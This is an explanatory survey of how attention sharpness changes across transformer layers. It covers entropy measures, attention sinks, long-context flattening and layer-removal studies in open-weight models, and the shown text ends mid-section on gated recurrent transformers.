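# How attention concentrates across transformer layers, and whether each layer is needed

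## What a transformer layer does

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) into predictions by passing one vector per token through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with one stack of six layers to encode the source sentence and another six to produce the translation. Most language models use a single, much deeper stack that predicts each token from the ones before it. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

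The layers of a stack share the same structure and differ only in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The design doesn't assign a particular job to any layer. To learn how the work is divided among the layers of a trained model, researchers have had to measure which tokens each layer draws on and whether the model could do without that layer.

### One token through one layer

When a model reaches "it" in the sentence "The kettle was boiling, so Anna took it off the stove", an embedding table supplies a starting vector for that token. The vector has a fixed width, d_model, which was 512 in the 2017 base model and is in the tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the initial state of the token's residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because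 all layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself.

A layer, or transformer block, has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and then the feed-forward sublayer (also called an MLP or FFN) processes each token separately.

In the arrangement that most language models use, each sublayer starts by normalising a copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of the vector's elements, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

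LayerNorm(v) = γ (v − μ)/σ + β

Many recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that doesn't subtract the mean. With either variant, the sublayer receives an input of controlled size while the stream itself stays unnormalised, an arrangement called pre-norm.

The attention sublayer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process "it", the head takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key of every token up to and including "it". Each dot product is a score, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. With suitably trained matrices, the query at "it" might score highly against the key at "kettle". A causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so the model cannot use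 tokens it has yet to predict.

The head then divides every score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of components in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. Without the division, longer vectors would therefore produce more extreme scores, which would make the gradient of the next step, the softmax function, too small for the model to learn well. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the attention weights, the shares of the head's attention that "it" gives to each token.

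The softmax gives a more concentrated distribution when the gaps between scores are larger. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 on three tokens become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

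Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) V

A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it draws on, and its values determine what it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable. In the 2017 base model, each attention sublayer had eight heads with vectors of length 64. An output matrix converts their results back to the full width of the stream. The original paper describes this as joining the eight results end to end and multiplying them by the matrix once. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results, so the heads in a layer contribute independently and additively.

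The model adds the result to the stream at "it". The feed-forward sublayer then normalises a copy of the updated stream and applies two linear maps with a simple nonlinear function between them. In the 2017 version that function replaces negative numbers with zero:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The first map widens the vector from 512 to 2,048 numbers, and the second brings it back to 512. The feed-forward sublayer doesn't move information between tokens, so anything it computes about kettles at "it" must come from what attention has already brought to that position.

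Let h(l) stand for the residual stream as it enters layer l, a(l) for the output of the attention sublayer and m(l) for the output of the feed-forward sublayer. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, slightly condensed, the layer is:

a(l) = SelfAttention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

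The original transformer used another order, post-norm, in which the network adds the sublayer's output to its input and normalises the sum. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this order produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so training has to begin with a warm-up of very small steps. On a German–English translation task, their post-norm model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, without a warm-up and about 34 with one. Pre-norm models trained well without a warm-up. Pre-norm has since become the most common choice in language models, according to *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024). *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) compares four placements, including "peri-norm", which normalises both the input and the output of each block. Post-norm rescales everything in the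 stream after each addition, so the plain sum in the last equation above no longer holds.

### Skipping a layer

Subtract h(l) from both sides of the update and what remains is the layer's contribution, a(l) + m(l) = h(l+1) − h(l). Apply the update to all L layers in turn, numbered from 0, and the final stream is the embedding plus every contribution:

h(L) = h(0) + [a(0) + m(0)] + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L−1) + m(L−1)]

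To skip layer s, an experimenter sets h(s+1) equal to h(s), which removes that layer's bracket from the sum. Layer s+1 then receives the stream with everything that earlier layers added to it. It can process this input because all layers take and return vectors of the same width. The output matrix still produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Equal layer width alone would also let the shortened network run, but its output could easily be worthless. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) showed this with image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They trained a 15-layer VGG network, a conventional design in which each layer passes on only its own output, and gave every layer 128 channels so that they could delete any layer. Deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. They then deleted single blocks from a 110-layer residual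 network, whose 54 blocks add their outputs to a running stream much as transformer layers do. This made no noticeable difference, except for a modest effect at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution.

Their explanation is that a signal can go through each residual block or around it, so n blocks offer 2ⁿ routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. VGG has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it. The same argument applies to the structure of a transformer, but only experiments can show whether a trained language model is equally tolerant, since its blocks may depend on each other far more than those of an image classifier.

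Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that deleting a layer removes its term from the sum and also disturbs every later term, because each layer computes its contribution from the stream that the previous layers have built up. If layer s is deleted, layer s+1 receives h(s) instead of the h(s+1) it was trained on. Its contribution changes, which alters the input of layer s+2, and so on to the top. Gromov and colleagues expect this mismatch to be very damaging in general, and mild only where the missing contribution was small compared with the stream. The shortened model still produces an output because the layers' contributions are added together, but the quality of that output depends on what training did with the layers.

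### Two claims about depth

One claim in this literature is that attention sharpens with depth, so that within a single forward pass (one run of the model on one input), heads in early layers spread their weight over many tokens and heads in later layers put most of theirs on a few. The other claim is that each layer performs computation that no other layer supplies, so removing any one of them seriously damages the model.

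In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, a preprint from December 2025, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra connect the concentration of attention to the need for each layer. They trained pre-norm transformers with two to three million parameters on synthetic tasks for which they could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. They report that in a six-layer model, attention is diffuse in layer 0 and by layer 5 concentrates on the answers that the evidence still allows, which they interpret as a stepwise elimination of hypotheses. Removing any single layer increased the model's error more than tenfold, and they conclude that each layer provides a "distinct and non-interchangeable refinement step". If each layer does rule out more hypotheses, that would explain both findings, because attention would have fewer hypotheses left to cover after each layer, and removing a layer would omit a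 step in the elimination.

Layer-removal studies of language models since 2024 appear to contradict the claim that every layer is needed. Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and its score on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU fell by less than three points. Gromov and colleagues could remove up to about half the layers of Llama 2 70B before its question answering collapsed, although removing any layers hurt performance on tasks that need reasoning. Csordás and colleagues contrast such results with interpretability research that traces single mechanisms across several layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most layers are spare.

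This comparison is still tentative, because the language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the synthetic-task models, and one group of researchers measured accuracy on exam questions while the other measured the exactness of probabilities. The term "non-interchangeable" also needs some care, because Agarwal and colleagues deleted layers and did not exchange them. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) treats overwriting one layer with a copy of another, swapping two layers, and deleting a layer as separate tests. In the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, using the copy test to choose which layers to delete did several times as much damage as using the swap test, while in Llama 3.1 8B the choice of test made no difference.

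### Why neither claim implies the other

Anyone with access to a model's internals can record its attention weights without disturbing it. But the weights alone aren't enough to determine whether a layer is needed, which depends on what happens when someone intervenes on that layer. The weights set only the proportions in which a head mixes value vectors. The layer's effect on the prediction also depends on what those vectors contain, on the feed-forward sublayer, and on whether another layer adds the same information to the residual stream.

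An attention head can put all its weight on one token and still add almost nothing to the layer's output. This happens when, for example, the head gives a weight of 1 to the first token in the text and that token's value vector is close to zero. If the rest of the layer also adds almost nothing, the whole layer can be removed without harming the model. Trained models contain similar heads, many of which direct much of their attention to the marker that opens the text, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the heads with the strongest sinks left accuracy near its baseline, while removing heads with weak sinks had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

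Conversely, a layer can be necessary even if its attention is diffuse. Suppose a task depends on the share of tokens so far that are numerals. A head can compute this by giving every token the same weight, the most diffuse attention possible, with a value of 1 for numerals and 0 for everything else. With three numerals among ten tokens, it returns 0.3. Concentrating the weights on a few tokens would make the answer wrong. If no other layer computes the share, the model cannot do the task without this one. Agarwal and colleagues may have found a similar case. They describe attention in layer 0 as diffuse, and the head whose removal does the most damage in their six-layer model is in that layer. They do not show how that head distributes its own weights, so the example is only suggestive.

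A layer can also be important mainly because of its feed-forward sublayer, which has no attention weights. Men and colleagues deleted parts of the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity, a next-token prediction score where lower is better. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only the feed-forward sublayer raised it to 12.35, and deleting only the attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. Whether the heads in that layer are sharp or diffuse would therefore have almost no bearing on whether the model needs the layer.

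## How the sharpness of attention is measured

Measures of sharpness start from the attention weights of one head at one position. If n tokens are visible from that position, the head has n weights, α₁ to αₙ. The usual summary is the attention entropy, which is the Shannon entropy of these weights:

H = −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight. It reaches its maximum, log n, when all n tokens have equal weight. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

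Dividing H by log n gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 for any number of tokens. Raising e to the power of H in nats (or 2 to the power of H in bits) gives the effective number of attended tokens. A head that spread its weight evenly over that many tokens would have the same entropy. A simpler measure is the largest attention weight.

Suppose a head attends to eight keys. After the scores are divided by √d_k, seven are equal and the eighth is higher by g. Softmax then gives the eighth key a weight of e^g/(e^g + 7).

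| Lead of the top score | Largest weight | Entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 2.37 | 0.79 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 1.8 |

Two heads can have almost the same largest weight but very different effective numbers of tokens. With a lead of 2, the top key has just over half the weight, and the effective number is above five because the other seven keys share the rest. A head that splits its weight evenly between two tokens has a largest weight of 0.5 and an effective number of 2.

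### Alignment and weight

Some research describes attention through query–key alignment, the cosine similarity between a query and a key. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine is only one factor in the score:

score = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos(q, k) / √d_k

Here ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the norms (lengths) of the vectors. In a head with d_k = 64, a query of norm 8 cancels the division by √d_k, so each score is the key's norm times the cosine. A key of norm 2 with a cosine of 0.9 then scores 1.8. A key of norm 6 with a cosine of 0.5 scores 3.0, so softmax gives it 3.3 times as much weight although it is less well aligned. A key's weight also depends on the scores of the competing keys. In the table, the same top score could produce a weight of 0.125 or 0.89, depending on the other seven scores.

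In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of key length from that of alignment with queries in Meta's LLaMA3-8B. The first token's keys were much shorter than those of other tokens, which would normally keep its scores small, but they were so well aligned with later tokens' queries that the first token still drew much of the attention. According to *SSA* (2025), inputs of large magnitude can widen the gaps between scores until attention collapses onto a single token, regardless of its relevance to the task.

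In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, a companion to their work on synthetic tasks, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) report the average cosine between the columns of a head's key matrix. This measures how spread out the matrix's learned directions are. Unlike query–key alignment, it involves no query, so it cannot show which tokens the head attends to.

### Four meanings of sharpening

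To test whether attention sharpens with depth, researchers compare the layers of one model at the same position in the same text. Attention can also sharpen over training, which means that the same layer has lower entropy on the same text at a later checkpoint. It can sharpen along the sequence too, if a trained layer concentrates more at later positions because the text so far has supplied more evidence. Attention usually gets flatter in a longer context, where a similar query has to pick out its target from more tokens.

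The sharpness of attention can change over training, across layers, and with context length, and evidence for one of these changes doesn't establish another. Gu and colleagues trained a ten-layer model with about 60 million parameters and saw heads begin to concentrate on the first token between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. This change over training doesn't show whether attention in the finished model is sharper in the later layers than in the early ones. A model could also have sharper attention in its later layers at every context length while attention in all its layers flattens as the context grows.

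### Averaging over heads and positions

A layer has many heads and a text has many positions, so published curves usually show averages. The result depends on whether entropy is calculated before or after averaging. Suppose eight heads each put all their weight on a different one of eight tokens. Every head has an entropy of 0, so their average entropy is 0. If a researcher averages the weights first, the resulting distribution is uniform and its entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight tokens.

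Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of attention weights averaged over heads is never lower than the average of the heads' separate entropies. This gap, the Jensen bias, grows when heads specialise in different tokens. If heads specialise more in deeper layers, the bias could hide real sharpening. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it by computing each head's entropy separately, at the last token of the prompt, and then averaging over heads.

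Using a single position also avoids averaging over positions with different numbers of visible tokens. The maximum entropy rises from 0 at the first token, which can attend only to itself, to 3 bits at position 8 and 10 bits at position 1,024, so an average over positions depends on the length of the text. This matters little when comparing layers of one model on the same text, but it can distort comparisons between texts or models. Agarwal and colleagues are inconsistent about which method they use. Their protocol specifies the last token only, but their description of the statistical tests refers to averages over heads and positions.

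Normalising by log n solves only part of the problem. A head that always splits its weight evenly between two tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.33 with eight visible tokens and 0.10 with 1,024, so it appears to sharpen even though its effective number of tokens stays at 2.

Two models' entropies can be incomparable if they were measured differently. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reports raw entropy for three models fine-tuned on grid puzzles. For two of them, the researchers averaged over heads and over all positions in the test grid. The third has a separate encoder, so they measured attention from the decoder's first position to the encoder's tokens. An entropy of 4 nats doesn't mean the same thing in both cases, and they compare the shapes of the curves across layers, not their heights. They also caution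 that lower entropy indicates more concentrated attention, "not better reasoning".

The average entropy of a layer's heads can mislead if the heads differ. If half of them have an entropy of 0 bits and the rest have 3 bits, the mean of 1.5 bits describes none of them. The mean could fall from one layer to the next because every head narrows its attention a little, or because a few heads put all their attention on a single token. Distinguishing these cases requires the entropy of each head.

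### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the hardest case for all these measures because they can make a head look sharp while it does almost nothing. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, where they averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. In the first two layers, recent tokens received more attention. In all later layers, every head attended heavily to the first token. An entropy curve for this model could therefore fall sharply after the second layer even if the later layers did nothing to narrow down an answer.

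Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. A head's weights have to add up to 1, so even when no earlier token is a good match, the weight has to go somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested whether the content of the first tokens matters by running Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book. When the model kept only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping those of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

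Gu and colleagues count a head as a sink head if the first token's average attention weight exceeds 0.3. They fixed the text length at 64 tokens because the share of sink heads tends to be lower for longer texts. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads were sink heads on ordinary text and 91% were on random tokens. The share was zero on text made of one repeated token. Identical tokens produce identical internal vectors in this model, so they all act as sinks and divide the attention.

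The most direct support for the softmax explanation comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which does not require the tokens' weights to add up to 1. No sinks appeared in these models. Xiao and colleagues made a smaller change, adding 1 to the softmax's denominator so that the weights can add up to less than 1, but this was less effective. The 160-million-parameter model they trained this way still needed several initial tokens to work well with a limited memory. Its perplexity was 19.90 when it kept one initial token and 18.01 when it kept four.

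*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks help a model by limiting how much information mixes between tokens. Over many layers, this mixing can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. A head that attends mostly to the first token takes in little information from the others. Barbero and colleagues derive a bound on how much a change in one token can affect another, and infer from it that larger models and models trained on longer texts should form stronger sinks. Their measurements on the Llama 3.1 family and on models they trained agree with this. In Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of these models, about 80% of heads formed strong sinks.

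They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, and tracked how the change spread through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text. This fits their account, though removing a marker that the model has learned to rely on may disturb its attention in other ways. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger claim, based on tasks in which the correct behaviour depends on a trigger.

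One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Its entropy is low either way, but Barbero and colleagues found that the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the opening marker the smallest. The head therefore changes the residual stream substantially when it attends to an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

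### Correcting for the value vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for this difference. A head's output is a sum of terms αⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the output matrix converts it to the stream's width. The measure is the norm of each whole term, ‖αⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, whereas earlier studies had looked only at αⱼ.

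They applied it to BERT-base, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The tokens that separate paragraphs received very large attention weights but contributed little to the output. For these separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the norm of f(x) was −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

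The correction can reverse a judgement of sharpness. In the earlier example with eight keys and a lead of 4, the top token has a weight of 0.89 and the entropy is 0.83 bits. If that token's transformed value vector has a norm of 0.1 and the others have a norm of 1, the top token supplies only 44% of the summed norms. The entropy of the tokens' shares in that sum is 2.57 bits, not far below the maximum of 3. The norm of the head's output is also at most 0.20, whereas it could reach 1 if all the vectors had a norm of 1.

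Norms are an imperfect measure of how much a token's contribution matters, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may make little use of a large contribution or depend on a small one. A sink token can also be necessary even when its contribution is small. If a token with 90% of a head's attention weight is removed, softmax redistributes that weight and the remaining tokens' weights become ten times as large. This is why the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose so steeply without its first tokens. Removing the whole head is different because it also removes the other tokens' contributions.

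### Why longer contexts flatten attention

The top key's weight also falls as the number of tokens grows, even if its score doesn't change. In the eight-key example, a lead of 4 gives the top key a weight of 0.89. With the same lead, its weight is 0.41 among 80 keys and 0.06 among 800, because each additional key adds to the denominator of the softmax.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this flattening is unavoidable under common conditions. Let δ be the spread of the scores, the difference between the highest score M and the lowest score m. No numerator in the softmax can exceed e^M, and the denominator is at least n·e^m, so for every token:

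α ≤ e^δ / n

If the spread δ has a fixed upper limit, every weight must shrink towards zero as n grows. The proof shows that δ has such a limit in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because the inputs come from a finite set of vectors and the continuous layers map a bounded set of vectors to another bounded set, whatever the length of the text. The paper also shows that the size of the query and key matrices, and of the vectors they act on, limits δ. Since normalisation controls the size of those vectors, a head can sharpen its attention substantially only if training enlarges its matrices.

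The theorem doesn't establish how soon the flattening becomes noticeable. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found values from 2.28 to 14.78, averaging 5.69. At the average spread, no token among 4,000 can have a weight above 0.074. At the largest spread, the bound allows a weight of nearly 1 and stays above one half until the context exceeds five million tokens.

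A small test model lost much of its accuracy as its attention flattened. Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Rescaling the scores to sharpen the weights whenever entropy was high raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. One reason is that the wrong item sometimes had the highest score in large sets, which sharper weights cannot correct.

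The top key's lead in score has to grow roughly with the logarithm of n to keep its weight constant. Several long-context methods multiply the scores by a factor that grows this way. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses this scaling in a simplified model where each token's query, key and value are the same vector, any two tokens have the same cosine, ρ, and the scores are multiplied by γ log n. If γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), attention becomes almost uniform as n grows and draws all the tokens together, while above that threshold each token attends only to itself. How fast the critical factor grows depends on the assumptions. If the scores are random Gaussian numbers, it grows with the square root of log n.

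Above the threshold in this model, the entropy of each token's attention approaches zero, so attention is nearly as sharp as possible. But the attention operation returns each token's own vector unchanged, so no information moves between tokens.

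## How attention changes from the first layer to the last

In 2019, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that some of BERT's heads spread their attention very broadly, especially in the lower layers. The same year, Vig and Belinkov found in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* that the deepest layers of GPT-2 attend over the longest distances. Distance is separate from sharpness, because a head can put all its weight on one token hundreds of positions back or spread it evenly over all the tokens in between.

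### A test on open-weight models

In their companion study of language models, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether attention sharpens with depth. In their small models trained on synthetic tasks, attention had reduced entropy by 85–90%. They expected a smaller reduction in language models, which handle far more varied text, so they set the threshold at a fall of more than 30% from the first layer to the last.

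They gathered 1,000 candidate prompts from Wikipedia, news, fiction, code and general-knowledge questions. For each model, they sorted the candidates into five equal groups by how uncertain the model was about the next token, then drew 15 from each group, for a total of 75. They measured entropy at the last token of each prompt.

| Model | Attention design | Training text | Entropy, first to last layer |
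|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Full multi-head | Curated textbook-style text and code | Falls 86% |
| Pythia-410M | Full multi-head | The Pile, a mixed public corpus | Falls 82% |
| Pythia-12B | Full multi-head | The Pile | Falls and rises, no percentage given |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Grouped-query | Web text | Falls 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Grouped-query with sliding window | Web text | Falls 20–30%, often unevenly |

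Phi-2 and Pythia-410M pass easily, Llama-3.2-1B passes by one percentage point, and Mistral-7B fails. The researchers write that reasonable changes to their thresholds would not alter any model's classification, but Llama-3.2-1B would fail at a threshold of 35%. One of the paper's figure captions also describes focusing as strong in Llama-3.2-1B and weak in Pythia-410M, but the text and summary table report the reverse.

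The percentages correspond to large differences in the effective number of attended tokens. Suppose the heads in a model's first layer have an entropy of 4 bits, equivalent to attention spread evenly over 16 tokens. A fall of 82% leaves 0.72 bits, or about 1.6 tokens, while a fall of 31% leaves 2.76 bits, or about 6.8 tokens. The same percentage describes a much smaller change when the initial entropy is lower. An 82% fall from 1 bit leaves 0.18 bits, which reduces the effective number only from 2 tokens to about 1.1.

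### Whether the attention design explains the differences

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to architecture. They describe focusing as strong in models with full multi-head attention, moderate in those with grouped-query attention, and weak or noisy in the Mistral family.

Full multi-head attention, the original 2017 design, gives each head its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. The researchers argue that the shared keys can't specialise as sharply because they have to serve four heads.

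Mistral-7B also has a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens in any one layer. The researchers tested its base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and Mixtral-8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model that has several feed-forward sublayers in each layer and routes each token through only some of them. They think that the window stops heads from gathering evidence across the whole prompt, and that the routing splits up the evidence further.

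None of these designs rules out sharp attention. With grouped-query attention, each query head still has its own query and softmax, so four heads that share keys can each put nearly all their weight on a different token. A sliding window restricts a head only when the prompt is longer than the window, and the paper gives no prompt lengths. Expert routing changes the feed-forward sublayers, so it can affect attention only through the residual stream.

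The choice of models also makes it hard to isolate the effect of attention design. Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B differ in attention, training text, number of parameters and number of layers (32 against 16). The researchers use the same figures to argue that cleaner training data produces stronger focusing, since Phi-2 was trained on curated text and shows the largest fall, while Llama-3.2-1B was trained on web text and shows a much smaller one. With so few models, either attention design or training data could explain the ranking. Mistral-7B has both the window and grouped queries, so its results can't be used to separate their effects.

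Pythia-12B fits the architectural explanation least well. It has full multi-head attention and comes from the same family as Pythia-410M, trained on the same corpus. Yet its attention sharpens in the early layers, spreads out in the middle layers and sharpens again in the late layers, so full multi-head attention does not guarantee steady sharpening. To test the effect of grouped queries fairly, researchers would need to train pairs of models that differ only in how many heads share their keys, using the same data and repeating the training from several random starting points.

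### What happens in the middle layers

Comparing only the first and last layers can't show whether entropy rose in between. Suppose one five-layer model has attention entropies of 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and 2 bits, and another has 4, 1, 3.5, 3 and 2. Entropy falls by 50% from the first layer to the last in both models, but in the second, attention sharpens abruptly at layer two, where entropy falls by 3 bits, and then spreads out again at layer three, where entropy rises by 2.5 bits.

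Entropy rises and falls this way across the layers of several open models. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have 28 layers each, and Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. They sampled 100 examples from each of 11 tasks, including mathematics, coding, general knowledge and questions about long documents. Average input length ranged from 78 tokens for grade-school mathematics to 3,760 for one long-document task. They measured entropy as Agarwal and colleagues did, but also divided it by log n, which doesn't affect the shape of the curve for any single prompt.

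In all three models, they found three phases:

- In the shallow layers, entropy falls sharply.
- In the middle layers, it rises gradually and then declines steadily.
- In the deep layers, it rises again before a final decline.

Chen and colleagues call this progression universal. It was consistent across tasks whose inputs differed greatly in content and length, which is good evidence that its shape doesn't depend much on the kind of prompt. The evidence that it holds across models is weaker, because two of the three models belong to the same family.

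The two Qwen3 models also resemble each other head by head, while Llama-3.2-1B has a different pattern. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern follows from the architecture, since the Qwen3 models have the same number of layers and heads. A shared training history could also explain the resemblance. Having the same number of heads wouldn't by itself make heads in the same positions alike, because the order of heads within a layer is largely arbitrary before training.

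The two studies give conflicting descriptions of Llama-3.2-1B. Agarwal and colleagues call the reduction in grouped-query models "weaker but monotone", meaning that entropy never rises from one layer to the next. Chen and colleagues describe two rises in the same model. The studies used different prompts, which might explain some of the disagreement, but the rises appeared in all 11 tasks. The 31% fall is compatible with either curve.

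Even where entropy falls overall, most of the fall may occur in a few layers. Agarwal and colleagues report that attention gradually becomes more focused through most of the network, then "sharpens dramatically" in the last three or four layers. The total drop from the first layer to the last combines both changes, so it can't show how much the middle layers contribute.

Individual heads don't follow the average either. In Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and colleagues looked for heads that stayed at one extreme in all 11 tasks. Four heads, all in the first two layers, always had a normalised entropy above 0.5. Three heads, in layers 4, 25 and 28, were always below 0.06. A low-entropy head can therefore appear well before the late fall in the average.

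### Small models on grid puzzles

Nishat and colleagues measured attention across the layers of three models fine-tuned on grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers trained one version of each model on small grids and another on large ones. They measured attention on two puzzles that all three models solved after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones.

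In Qwen3-1.7B, attention entropy starts between 4 and 4.4 nats, equivalent to attention spread evenly over roughly 55 to 80 tokens, and falls in the final layers. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen1.5-MoE, it starts near 5.5 to 6 nats and falls quickly to between 2 and 3, with another marked drop around layer 20. The early drop doesn't fit well with the idea that expert routing prevents attention from focusing strongly, although the researchers measured it on only two puzzles.

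Only the third model, T5Gemma, has a separate encoder, so its profile describes the decoder's attention to the encoder's output. After training on small grids, the entropy of this attention stayed between about 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the decoder. After training on large grids, it dropped sharply from the middle layers onwards and reached about 1 nat by the end, as if attention were spread evenly over fewer than three tokens.

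The two versions of T5Gemma have the same architecture, so the difference between their depth profiles must come from training. A model's attention design therefore doesn't fully determine its profile, though architecture may still matter. In Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, the choice of training grids made almost no difference to the profile, even though it determined whether the model solved the puzzles.

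Qwen3-1.7B is also one of the models in which Chen and colleagues found three phases, beginning with a sharp early fall. On the grid puzzles, however, the main change came in the final layers. Nishat and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of the model and a different task, and they averaged over many positions in the test grid, whereas Chen and colleagues used only the last token. Any of these differences could have changed the curve. Nishat and colleagues treat their profiles as exploratory and say these don't represent puzzles in general.

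### The same layers applied repeatedly

In an ordinary transformer, attention can sharpen between two layers because the layers have different query and key matrices or because the residual stream has changed. Recurrent transformers can help separate these causes. They run the same layers several times with the same matrices, so only the residual stream changes from one pass to the next.

Chen and colleagues trained models in which a few heads run again before the feed-forward sublayer. They followed one head in layer 2 through three passes and estimated each token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its value vector. In the first pass, the contributions were spread over content words and grammatical words. In the second, the contribution of "risk" in a medical question rose by 337%, and that of "carbon" in a science question by 4,442%, while words such as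 "of" and "the" contributed less. In the third, the contributions shifted further towards tokens relevant to the answer.

This suggests that a head can concentrate its attention because its input has changed, without any change in its weights. However, the result is qualitative and comes from one head on selected examples. Large percentage increases can also start from very small shares. For example, a token whose share of attention rises from 0.1% to 4.5% has gained 4,400% but still has only a small part of the total.

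A non-monotone profile appears in another recurrent design, but it concerns a different quantity. Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, analysed a model with one opening layer, five shared layers that run six times, and five closing layers. After each pass through the shared layers, a learned gate g blends the old state with the newly computed one:

new state = g × old state + (1 − g) × proposed state

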